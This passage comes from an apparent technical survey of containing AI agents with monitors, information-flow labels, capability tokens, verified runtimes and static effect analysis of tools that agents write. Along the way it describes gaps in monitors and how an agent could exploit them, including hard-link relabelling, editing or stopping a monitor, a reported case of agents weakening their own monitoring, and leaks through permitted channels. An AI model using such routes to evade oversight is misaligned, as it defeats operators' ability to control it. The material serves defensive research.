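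*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and compares how many can be checked from each position. A gateway in front of the tool servers can check one, the harness's own permission system can check five, and a monitor in the kernel can check 13. One of the remaining two is a tool that only computes in memory, which has no effect for a policy to forbid. The other is a job handed to a scheduler, where coverage depends on how the monitor is set up. Even combining all the checks above the kernel leaves five routes unchecked, including a program that keeps running after the call that started it has returned.

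The figure of 13 describes what is possible from this position. When Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane on 15 test actions, it checked seven and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no hook on those channels. Their tests covered only four of the 15 routes, and the other results come from analysing the designs. An operator who claims that every effect passes through the monitor needs to show this for the specific monitor in use.

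### How Tether runs a command

Predicting what a shell command will do is difficult, and running it to find out may do the damage. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, avoid the choice by running the command where its effects aren't yet real. Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, handles each command in six steps:

1. It starts the command on a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes go to a scratch directory.
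2. A tracing program records the system calls of the command and of every process it starts.
3. A proxy holds back each outgoing network request and records where it is going.
4. Tether translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, write, copy and upload.
5. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the information-flow labels on the data.
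6. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether has to check a network request while the command is still running, because the command may need the reply and a sent request can't be recalled. The proxy holds the request while Tether translates and checks the calls recorded so far. Tether then forwards or drops the request.

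The translation in step 4 involves guesswork. The trace shows that a process read `customers.csv` and later wrote to `report.txt`, but not whether the written bytes came from the customer file. Tether assumes that they did. It records a write as a copy if the process has already read one file, as a combination if it has read several, and as data from the model if it has read none. Because printed output goes to the model, Tether records a print as the model reading every file the process has read. Similarly, it records an upload as an upload of every file the process has read. These assumptions cause false alarms, but they let Tether follow data without analyzing the program that handles it.

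### Labels that follow the data

Tether keeps a label σ(*r*) for each file *r* and a label *T* for the model's context, meaning all the text the model has received so far. With only two labels, Public and Sensitive, *a* ⊔ *b* is the stricter of the two, and *a* ⊑ *b* means that *a* is no stricter than *b*. Tether also allows longer scales and a second scale for whether data are trustworthy. The main rules are:

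| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| read file *r* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) |
| write to file *r* from the context | σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| copy file *s* to file *d* | σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*) ⊔ loc(*d*) |
| upload file *s* | no change; the policy allows it only if *T* ⊔ σ(*s*) ⊑ Public |

The label loc(*d*) represents the location of the folder that contains *d*, and it is Public throughout this example. Copying data from one file to another leaves *T* unchanged because the data don't reach the model.

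Sistla and colleagues explain the rules with a company inventory and an upload to GitHub. The same steps can be applied to the reporting agent. At the start, `customers.csv` is Sensitive, and the other files and the context are Public.

| Step | Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload `report.txt` | Public | allow |
| 2 | copy `customers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | allow |
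| 3 | upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | refuse |
| 4 | upload `status.txt`, a copy of a public template | Sensitive | allow |

In step 1, *T* ⊔ σ(`report.txt`) is Public ⊔ Public = Public, so the monitor allows the upload. In step 3, it is Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive, so the monitor refuses the same command. Copying the data through any number of intermediate files doesn't change the result, because each copy keeps the label.

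Labels improve on the two-state automaton at step 4, since the automaton would have refused every upload after step 2. The advantage disappears if the agent displays the customer file instead of copying it, because *T* then becomes Sensitive and the monitor refuses all later uploads in the session.

When `weekly_summary` opens every file in the folder and tries to post its summary, Tether records an upload of each file the process has read, including `customers.csv`. It drops the request and discards any changes the tool made. The agent can run a corrected version immediately, as long as the failed run did not expose any of `customers.csv` to the model. The operator could also have prevented the read by using capability tokens, which are unforgeable values that code must hold to perform an effect. The tool would have received tokens only for the other files.

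A gate on tool calls can keep some history too. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, ordinary rules in its gateway consider only the current request, but rules in a newer language called Dogwood can refer to earlier events in the session. Sistla and colleagues wrote their example in Dogwood. If the agent has a proper file-copying tool, one rule can forbid uploading a direct copy of the sensitive file within a limited period, 24 hours by default. A copy of a copy needs a second rule. With *m* different actions that can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

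*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns, which for three actions and four copies is already 120, and a fifth copy evades them all. One broad rule could forbid uploading any file written after the sensitive one was read, but it would also refuse step 4.

Labels partly solve the problem of `customers_old.csv`, the leftover copy that the automaton did not cover. If the agent makes the copy while Tether is running, the copy is Sensitive from the start. If an employee made it last year, it gets whatever label the operator's initial rules assign. Those rules match patterns in file names, so a rule for any name containing `customers` would cover this copy, but not one called `backup.csv`.

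### What Lean proves and what people have to trust

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language and label rules in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definition that the proofs refer to, so there is no separate program that might differ from it.

Some of the theorems hold for every policy in the language. Adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action doesn't change any labels. If one policy requires another, no rule in the first can permit what the second forbids. This lets an operator add permissions for a new tool without weakening the central prohibitions.

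Other theorems concern a particular policy. For a starting state *S*₀ and a description of bad states, the claim to prove is

for every finite sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ of actions, the state reached from *S*₀ under the policy is not bad.

As with the reporting agent's automaton, the proof is by induction and covers tools that don't exist yet. A language model drafts the proof and Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem.

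For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, Sistla and colleagues proved seven such statements. One is that data labelled Secret never leave the machine, and that Sensitive data reach only the machine and the application's own services. This theorem traces data through the sequence of actions independently of the labels, so it also shows that the label rules track the data correctly. Another is that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

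All of this is about abstract actions, and it holds for a real machine only if the trusted base also works correctly. Tether's trusted base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, Lean and the translation from system calls to actions. The Linux kernel alone is far larger than the supervisor that Anderson considered too big to analyse.

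No theorem covers the translation, which is the part most specific to Tether. Early versions didn't handle hard links, which give a file a second name. If Tether misses the link, an agent can give `customers.csv` the second name `notes.txt`, which is labelled Public, and upload it. The theorems would still hold, because the translation would have produced an upload of a public file, which the monitor is right to allow.

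To find such gaps, the team generated random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They ran each operation by a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy command, a pipeline or a direct transfer inside the kernel, and compared Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks, for up to 15 rounds each. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed the problems they found. A second model discarded any move outside Tether's scope, so the attacker couldn't try everything a real one could. Neither test can show that no gaps remain.

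### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks in 88 small Linux environments, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in ten larger ones. In the adversarial runs, the agent also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second language model reviews each command before it runs. They tested auto mode with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

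| | Tether | Auto mode, default | Auto mode with Tether's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked, of 199 | 199 | 173 | 164 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: false alarms, of 218 harmless runs | 5 | 77 | 32 |
| LinuxArena: attacks blocked, of 145 | 145 | 142 | 143 |
| LinuxArena: false alarms, of 1,372 harmless runs | 69 | 78 | 23 |

Tether's false-alarm rates were 2.3% and 5.0%. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy raised fewer false alarms and missed only two attacks. Neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, which is the case that matters most for agents that write their own tools.

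Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from agents editing protected system files without being asked to, and seven came from agents contacting hosts not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider those 57 refusals correct. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search through the whole disk, which opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether then treats the model as having read them and blocks its later actions. A monitor that relies only on system calls can't avoid this.

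The counts in the table include only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The team left out runs that depended on outside services they couldn't imitate, runs they couldn't replay to the end, and runs that used background processes or databases, whose internal workings Tether doesn't yet model. They also left out runs in which the harm was in the meaning of what the agent did, such as a malicious change to code it was allowed to edit.

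The paper reports these exclusions as percentages, without counts. Of the replayable runs outside the main test, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required judging content, which no monitor of this kind can do. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, with stricter rules that forbid background processes and databases. Such rules would also stop harmless runs, since many ordinary programs use a database.

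Tether's perfect result therefore covers only the kinds of attack it can follow, and blocking all 344 of those doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. An attacker who knows the system would choose one of the excluded methods, unless the operator adopts the stricter rules. The team used no information about the harmful side tasks when they set the labels and permissions for each task. But they repeatedly refined the policy against runs from the same benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar work could well be higher.

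Speed is another open problem. The tracing program is so slow that it delayed the experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one that runs in the kernel, the approach ActPlane takes.

### Keep the monitor out of the agent's reach

The induction for the reporting agent assumed that no module can change the monitor or its state, and Tether's proofs assume the same. An agent that can edit the rules, reset a label or stop the monitoring process can make the policy fail even though every theorem still holds. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system that monitored them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

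A check inside a tool gives little protection, because new code can bypass that tool, as `weekly_summary` did. A check in the harness covers more, but if the harness loads agent-written code into its own process, that code shares memory with the check and may be able to alter it. AWS argues for enforcement outside both the agent and its tools, because the operator can't trust the model's plan.

How to arrange this depends on where the agent runs. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes agents in Amazon's cloud, each running in a sealed environment whose network settings let it send data only to the gateway, so code the agent writes can't bypass it. Joos and Pradel run the tools in one container, a walled-off part of the machine, and keep the agent and the monitor outside it. When everything runs on a developer's computer, they rely on a rule that denies tools access to the monitor. This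 is weaker because a mistake in the rules exposes the monitor.

ActPlane lets an agent add rules for itself and its child agents as it works, but only rules that restrict them further. A privileged process loads the monitor and the operator's rules into the kernel before the agent starts, and the agent can't write to either. A check inside the kernel rejects any change that would remove an inherited rule or create a label satisfying one of that rule's exceptions. An attacker who takes over the agent can at most remove the rules the agent itself added.

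An agent with administrator rights can undo this enforcement. Zheng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an attacker who has taken over the kernel or gained the right to load programs into it. The policy in Tether's experiments lets an agent become an administrator if it has read nothing sensitive or untrusted, because some system-administration tasks require those rights. This is safe only if an administrator inside the sandbox has no power over the monitor outside it. The reporting agent needs access to only one folder and one host, so its operator can refuse it administrator rights altogether.

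## Limit what any new tool can be given

The operator can refuse the reporting agent administrator rights, but that helps only if the refusal also applies to every tool the agent writes later. It does if new tools use the agent's existing permissions and never add their own. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, states the principle as "Capability grows; authority does not." Capability here means what the agent knows how to do, and authority means what it has permission to do. `weekly_summary` gives the reporting agent a quicker way to produce a report, but it should not give the agent access to any new folder or host.

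### From checking the system to checking one module

Without this principle, what the agent may do has to be decided again with each new tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who tricks an agent into installing a tool expands what the agent can do for the rest of the session, rather than causing only one bad action. One remedy the paper discusses, used in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, is to cut off the agent's access after every change until someone authorises it again.

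A fixed grant avoids the interruption. Let *G* be the set of effects that the agent's grant permits, and *E*(*m*) the set of effects that module *m* can cause. Suppose someone has established for the existing modules that

*E*(*m*₁) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*m*ₙ) ⊆ *G*.

When the agent adds a module *m*, the whole set stays within *G* exactly when *E*(*m*) ⊆ *G*, so only the new module needs to be checked.

This works only if the grant stays the same and the new module can't alter the old ones. It also covers only rules that can be checked one effect at a time, such as "upload only to the reporting host". If every upload obeys that rule, so does every sequence of uploads. The rule "no upload after reading `customers.csv`" depends on the order of effects. The grant permits both the read and the upload, so enforcing this rule still requires the two-state automaton or Tether's labels.

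### Capability tokens

To check that *E*(*m*) ⊆ *G* for code that nobody has read, a system can make every effect require a capability token. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, which *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites for its own version. Normally a program opens a file by naming it, and the operating system checks whether the user who started the program may open that file. All the user's programs then have the same access, whether they need it or not. With tokens, a program needs a token for the file as well as its name, and it can only get the token from code that already has it.

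*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a scheme requires of the programming language. Code must not be able to forge tokens or bypass them, and tokens must govern every safety-relevant effect that the runtime can't contain in another way. A single unguarded way to send data defeats the scheme, as the unguarded `ping` command defeated Claude Code's approval prompts.

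L3M is a runtime for agents written in Lean, the language that Sistla and colleagues used for Tether's proofs. A person writes the first agent's grant, which has separate entries for network access, Git, shell commands, starting child agents and so on. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant and none for the rest. A token carries its own limits. The file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the network token lists the hosts. In simplified form, the operation that sends a web request has the type

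fetch : NetCap → HttpRequest → HttpResponse,

where NetCap is the type of the network token. Code without such a token can't even express the call. L3M also leaves out of the model's list any tool that needs tokens the agent lacks.

The trusted code that carries out an effect checks the token's limits again when it does so, because a file path that looks harmless as text can lead out of the permitted folder through a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location.

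To prevent forgery, L3M lets only the module that defines a type of token construct tokens of that type. A checker runs in every build and rejects code that breaks this rule. It also rejects code that writes a file or starts a process directly, unless that code is in a short list of trusted modules. The checker examines code after Lean has expanded it, so a programmer can't hide a forbidden call behind another name.

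### Admitting `weekly_summary`

An agent in L3M makes a tool by writing a Lean program into a folder of its own. If the program passes three admission checks, it becomes a tool the next time the agent starts.

1. **Form.** The file must contain a single expression. It may not contain tactics (small programs that run while Lean checks a proof), compiler options or local recursion. L3M also rejects a program that relies on unsafe or native code, constructs a token, or assumes any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.
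2. **Type.** The expression must have the type `ToolProgram`, which includes a list of declared effects. Lean gives the program only the operations that belong to those effects, so a program that uses an undeclared one has a type error.
3. **Permitted effects.** The declared effects must be among the 11 classes that L3M allows for agent-written programs, and the agent must hold tokens that cover them.

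L3M checks the shape of the file before Lean elaborates it (turns the source text into a fully typed expression), because elaboration can run code contained in the source. A malicious file could delete a folder during elaboration, and rejecting the file afterwards would not restore the folder. L3M waits until after elaboration to enforce its restrictions on what the expression refers to, because it needs the finished expression to inspect.

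The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns about the same danger, since tactics and similar code can do anything when they run. It treats unreviewed AI-generated programs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool that builds them in a sandbox and checks the result outside the sandbox.

`weekly_summary` reads files and sends a web request, so its declaration would look like this:

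```
description : "Summarise the project folder and post the result"
footprint   : ["FsReadEffects", "NetEffects"]
```

The footprint is L3M's name for the declared effects. It lists kinds of effect but not particular hosts, which come from the agent's grant through the network token. Suppose the grant names only the project folder and the reporting host. Different versions of the tool then fail at different points:

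| Version of `weekly_summary` | Result |
|---|---|
| declares only `FsReadEffects` but sends a request | fails the type check |
| constructs its own network token for another host | fails the form check |
| declares both effects and sends to `backup.example` | becomes a tool, but L3M refuses the request when it runs |
| declares both effects and sends to the reporting host | runs, even if the summary quotes `customers.csv` |

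If the grant had no network access, L3M would not offer any of these versions to the model.

The version in the last row is the leak from the first Friday, and L3M would not even send it for review. By default, L3M reviews a call only if it cannot undo the effects and no token limits their reach. Here the operator had already approved the reach by naming the reporting host. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable. L3M's file token covers whole folders, so the operator's simplest fix is to move `customers.csv` to a folder the token doesn't cover.

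Zhao and colleagues use the programming language Scala to type-check all the code the model writes, not just the tools it saves. The code can use only the variables, tools and tokens available at the point in the program where it will run, and the compiler accepts or rejects it as a whole. In one example, the model was asked to subtract 50 from a balance and return the new number. The model wrote code that would do the subtraction but return text, so the compiler rejected it and the balance stayed at 100. An ordinary Python interpreter would have changed the balance before reaching the error. On a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's attempts, and the model used the error messages to try again.

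### What Amazon proved about L3M

Eisenach and colleagues state L3M's main guarantees as Lean theorems about the code that L3M runs. They proved that L3M creates a token only for a permission in the grant, that narrowing a grant never produces an extra token, and that an agent can't issue a grant to itself. For agent-written programs, they proved that any file that passes the check on its shape contains no forbidden syntax, and that an accepted program directly names only definitions that L3M permits.

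Each of these facts concerns a single check. The build checker, rather than a theorem, keeps code from forging tokens. The theorem about definitions doesn't cover everything those definitions depend on. No theorem covers the whole process of loading a program, which also relies on Lean's elaborator and on the trusted code that carries out effects. The claim that a malicious source file can do no more than its type allows therefore rests on an argument about the design, supported by tests. Eisenach and colleagues say they have not proved that such a file cannot affect the machine while L3M loads it. They also have no theorem about a whole session.

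The type check is strong evidence that the tool can't exceed its declaration through an honest mistake, such as forgetting to declare network access. The evidence is weaker for a file designed to attack the loader. An operator who expects such files could load new programs in a sandbox first, as the Lean manual recommends.

The theorems' protection also depends on their wording. If an agent edits L3M's own source code, the build will reject a change that breaks a theorem but not one that weakens the theorem's statement. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent to control the specification.

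### Agent libOS checks each operation

Agent libOS follows the same principle, but it relies on checks while a tool runs more than on checks before admission. Zhang lists six conditions for every operation, and all of them must hold:

1. The process that makes the request is live.
2. It holds a capability for this operation on this resource.
3. The operation is within the ceiling for the current task, if the operator has set one.
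4. A fixed policy allows the operation, or a person has approved it.
5. The agent has enough of its budget left.
6. The operation goes through one of the runtime's built-in functions, which identifies the exact resource.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. If the reporting agent has no capability for a second host, a person clicking "approve" doesn't give it one. The runtime also records its decisions, but it never treats a record as permission.

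Zhang's main invariant concerns growth. Let *A* be the set of actions the model can see, *C* the agent's authority over resources that already exist, and *M* the ceiling on its task. With Δ⁺ for an expansion, the invariant is

Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*C* and Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*M*.

Seeing more actions never by itself gives the agent more authority or raises the limit on the authority it can be given. This applies when the agent activates a skill, registers a tool, connects to a server, restores a saved state or starts a child agent.

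The limit applies only to existing resources. An agent that creates a new object in the runtime's memory gets access to that object, and an agent that starts from an approved package may get a private folder with the package's files. The operator can also grant more access later. This may open existing data to the agent and its tools, but the permission comes from the operator's decision, not from the arrival of a new tool.

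In Agent libOS, an agent-written tool can reach the runtime through only one function, and every request through it must meet the conditions above. A version of `weekly_summary` that contacts the wrong host would therefore register without trouble and fail when it runs on Friday. L3M wouldn't detect the wrong host any earlier, but it would reject a tool that uses the network without declaring it. Neither system has been proven to confine malicious source code. Zhang describes the TypeScript sandbox as an extra layer of defence, not a proven barrier.

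Unlike L3M, Agent libOS checks information flow. The runtime keeps labels on data, and the operator controls a list of how sensitive the data sent to each destination may be. If the operator has labelled `customers.csv` as sensitive and not cleared the reporting host for such data, the runtime refuses the upload. For some destinations, a person can approve a single release of one exact piece of data, which keeps its label afterwards.

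### Grants for child agents

An agent that could give a child more permissions than it has itself would have an easy way around its own limits. The usual rule is that a child's grant must lie within its parent's. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies this rule to skills that call other skills, and shows by induction that permissions can only shrink along a chain *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ:

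*G*(*s*ₖ) ⊆ *G*(*s*ₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ *G*(*s*₁).

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) includes in each grant the purpose of the task, the labels of the data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of children it may create. A child's purpose must fall under its parent's, its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's, and its number of levels must be smaller. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a child. The parent may send data to the user and to an internal destination, but the child may send it only to the user. If text hidden in the contract leads the parent to request a child that can also send data to an outside web address, the monitor refuses to create that child.

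Something other than the agents has to work out the narrower grant. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure computes it as the overlap between the parent's permissions and those of the child's role. It also sets ceilings on cost, irreversible effects and other quantities, and these ceilings can only fall along the chain. L3M refuses a request that exceeds the parent's grant instead of trimming it to fit. Each parent also lends its children model calls from its own allowance, so starting children doesn't create extra calls.

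In L3M, a child agent's grant isn't always a subset of its parent's stored grant, because the child legitimately receives access to the parent's own Git branches, which the stored grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues found this counterexample and proved a looser bound, in which a descendant's grant lies within the first agent's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions. That bound no longer applies once a person issues a new grant to an agent further down the chain.

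Permissions also have to end when the task does. A child may be waiting in a queue when the user cancels its parent's task, and then resume after the cancellation. DelegateGuard therefore revokes the permissions of all descendants along with the parent's. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a child tried to send data after such a cancellation. DelegateGuard blocked all five, while a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them all.

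### Leaks within the grant

All of this depends on the first grant being narrow. Tran-Truong and colleagues replayed 45 attacks on five office workflows, keeping the monitor the same and changing the grant. No attack succeeded when the grant covered only what each task needed. Adding one outside web address for convenience let 30 of the 45 through, even though the monitor enforced the grant correctly.

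A narrow grant still has to permit some destinations. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a monitor ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends, it can't prevent leaks through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. Such a monitor uses only things like the sender, purpose, labels and destination, so it has to treat a harmless message and a secret one alike if these are the same for both. In a separate set of attacks, the leaks came from a code-review task whose comments were public. The grant let the agent post data about an undisclosed vulnerability there, so a secret could pass even with the correct label. The untrusted agent also declared the labels itself and could leave them out. Tether works out labels from system calls instead of relying on the agent.

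Odersky and colleagues use types to protect the data inside a program. When a program reads a classified file, it gets the contents in a wrapper. The program can apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no tokens and so has no effects, and the result stays in the wrapper. Under this scheme, `weekly_summary` could summarise `customers.csv`, but the compiler would reject any code that posts the summary. In 131 trials on each of two models, some with hidden instructions and some with direct requests for secrets, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5, the weaker of the two models, leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them. The scheme doesn't cover leaks through indirect signals, such as how long a computation takes.

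The operator can also divide the work between two agents. Eisenach and colleagues describe one agent that can read private files but has no network access, and another that has network access but can't read the files. If the first sends the second one message of fixed length *k* bytes, and no other channel connects them, the second can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the files, however much it sends. This limit doesn't help much with reports, since a 2,000-byte summary has room for about a hundred customer names. It is more useful when the first agent can only choose from a few fixed answers. A choice among three carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. L3M doesn't enforce such a limit yet.

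### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured the loss in performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a container and an instruction, then tests the container's final state. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task. The measure, pass@3, is the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt.

| Configuration | pass@3 | Tokens per successful attempt |
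|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M with only undoable or bounded tools | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| The same, without agent-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

"Tokens" in this table means the units of text that a model reads and writes, not capability tokens. An undoable tool is one whose effects L3M can reverse, for example by restoring a file's earlier contents. A bounded tool is one whose reach a capability token limits in advance. The shell is neither undoable nor bounded. It runs commands in a sandbox without network access, but L3M can't reverse their effects.

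Removing the shell shows most clearly how much the restrictions reduce performance, because the harness stays the same. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the agent kept about two thirds of its pass@3 score. The number of successful attempts fell more sharply, from 34 to 18. Letting the agent write its own programs added 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful such programs are. The prompt also did not encourage the agent to write them.

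The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret because Claude Code's shell could reach the network, unlike L3M's, and nobody had tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or handling of context. L3M used far more text than Claude Code, despite making nearly the same number of model calls per success. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to the untuned harness. They also chose the tasks partly by how quickly Claude Code had finished them in a public run, which may favour Claude Code.

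The other option is to keep the shell and review each command. In L3M, a second model reviews the call, and the agent can defend it, switch to a safer tool or give up. A person decides only if the two models still disagree, which happened for 2.4% of the reviewed calls. Review did not significantly change the number of tasks solved, but it required about 85% more model calls and 50% more text per attempt. A model's approval is also weaker evidence than a token's limit, and Eisenach and colleagues don't treat review as a security boundary.

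Odersky and colleagues found that capability tokens had almost no negative effect on agents' performance. Agents that wrote type-checked Scala scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer service than agents that called tools in the usual way. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, they solved 41.7%, compared with 43.3% for agents that called tools in the usual way. But the Scala agents could still run shell commands on the software problems. The type checker can't check what a program does outside Scala, so for these commands the guarantee depends entirely on the operator's list of permitted commands.

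## Analyse a new tool's code before admitting it

L3M can compare a tool's declared effects with its code because agents write its tools in Lean. Most agents write Python, JavaScript or shell scripts, and these languages have no type that lists a program's effects. Whoever admits such a tool must either trust its declaration or work out the effects from the code.

A tool's declarations alone are poor evidence of what it can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but in at least one major agent this list only turns off the confirmation prompts for those tools. The skill can still use others, and nothing checks the list against the skill's scripts. Of the 6,061 skills with readable headers, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those omitted something they could do. A language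 model judged what each skill could do, so these figures are estimates.

### Collecting every possible effect

Static effect analysis works out what a program could do without running it. It replaces exact values, such as the path `project/sales.csv`, with summaries that cover many values, such as "any path in the folder `project`" or "any text". It then collects every effect the code could have for any value the summaries cover. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977.

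Each kind of code has its own rule:

| Code | What the analysis records |
|---|---|
| `open(p)` | a read of every path that the summary of `p` covers |
| `requests.post(u, data)` | a transfer to every host that the summary of `u` covers |
| `if` with two branches | the effects of both branches |
| a call to another function | the effects of that function's code |
| a loop | the effects of its body, repeated until the summaries stop changing |

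Some loops would keep the analysis running forever. For example, a loop that adds `/old` to a path on each pass produces an endless series of new paths. The analysis then replaces the individual paths with a broader summary, such as "any path that begins with `project`". This step, called widening, loses detail but lets the analysis finish.

Let *E*(*p*) be the effects that program *p* can really have, and *Ê*(*p*) the effects that the analysis collects. The analysis is sound if *E*(*p*) ⊆ *Ê*(*p*) for every program. If *D* is the set of declared effects and the analysis finds that *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *D*, then

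*E*(*p*) ⊆ *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *D*,

so the tool can't exceed its declaration. *Ê*(*p*) can also include effects that never happen, so some harmless tools fail the check.

Because the analysis counts both branches of every `if`, it finds code that a test run would miss, such as an upload that happens only on Fridays. Pandey and colleagues ran almost all of their skills in a sandbox. About half of the skills contained evidence that they could use a shell, but only about one in twelve used one during the run. In one group of skills, a setup script permanently changes the agent's configuration. No other file in the skill refers to that script, so the test runs never started it.

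### When the answer has to be "any effect"

Python's `eval` runs text as code. If the text arrives while the tool is running, for example from a web page, it isn't available to analyse in advance. A dynamic import, where the tool computes the name of the package to load, causes the same problem. So does starting another program, because the tool's own code contains only the command. In each case, a sound analysis must assume that the tool could have any effect, written ⊤. No sensible declaration permits every effect, so the tool fails the check.

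*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies these rules to skills. One reachable `eval` gives the whole program the result ⊤. A program that a script starts also counts as ⊤, unless it is another of the skill's scripts that the analysis has covered. *NodeShield* (2025) enforces declared effects on JavaScript packages. It has separate permissions for starting a program and for loading native code, which is code already compiled for the processor. The started program or the native code can bypass NodeShield's enforcement and so have any other effect. Native code is a problem for Python tools too, since many popular packages are partly written in C.

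If Pandey and colleagues are right that half of published skills can run shell commands, a strict analyser could reject up to half of them. *JSAI* (2014), an analyser for JavaScript, lists three ways to handle `eval`: forbid it, run it in a sandbox, or extend the analysis when the new code arrives. JSAI forbids it, and none of the 28 real programs in its tests used it. Forbidding `eval` should be even easier when an agent writes the tool, because the harness can return the error and the model can rewrite the code.

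Other features of Python are harder to forbid. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a program can redefine what `+` does to its own objects, so even an addition can hide an effect. *PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) says that no static analysis can be sound for all of Python's features. Strictly, an analyser that always answered ⊤ would be sound but useless, so a useful one has to support part of the language and answer ⊤ for everything else.

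Many analysers skip code they can't interpret. According to *SEA* (2017), most analyses of languages like Python and JavaScript ignore code that a program generates as it runs, which makes them unsound. Skipping code can make a dangerous tool look safe. The static analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) detected both of the deliberately vulnerable Python servers in a test collection but none of the seven JavaScript ones, and it gave a risk score of 0.0 to a server built to execute malicious code. Running the servers exposed all nine. An empty list of effects is therefore reassuring only if the analyser reports code it can't read.

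### Analysing `weekly_summary` by hand

Suppose the reporting agent's new tool looks like this:

```
import os, requests

def weekly_summary():
    parts = []
    for name in os.listdir("project"):
        with open("project/" + name) as f:
            parts.append(f.readline() + f.readline())
    requests.post("https://reports.example/upload",
                  data="".join(parts), allow_redirects=False)
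```

It takes the first two lines of each file in the folder and sends them to the reporting host. The analysis goes through it as follows:

| Code | Summary of the result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `os.listdir("project")` | any list of file names | lists the folder |
| `"project/" + name` | any path in `project` | none |
| `open(...)` and `readline()` | any text | reads any file in `project` |
| `requests.post(...)` | any reply | sends text to `reports.example` |

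The last row is correct only because the tool turns redirects off. By default, the `requests` library follows a server's redirect to another address, and some redirects make it send the same data there. Without `allow_redirects=False`, the sound entry would be "sends text to any host". Someone has to write such an entry for every library function that can have an effect, and a mistake in one entry makes the analysis wrong for every tool that uses that function.

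The analysis shows that the tool reads files and sends data to the network. It can't identify the files because the folder's contents are known only when the tool runs. The folder could contain `customers.csv`, and the policy forbids any upload after a read of that file, so a sound analysis has to reject the tool.

The rejection is right in this case, but the analysis would also reject the tool if it were harmless because the operator had moved `customers.csv` elsewhere. If the agent corrected the tool by adding a line that skips any file called `customers.csv`, the analysis might still reject it, because summaries that can only express "any path in this folder" can't represent the exception. Finer summaries would fix this, but they wouldn't help with a tool that reads its list of files from a settings file. The operator can either reject all such tools, including the harmless ones, or check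 each path when the tool tries to open it.

### Combining analysis with run-time checks

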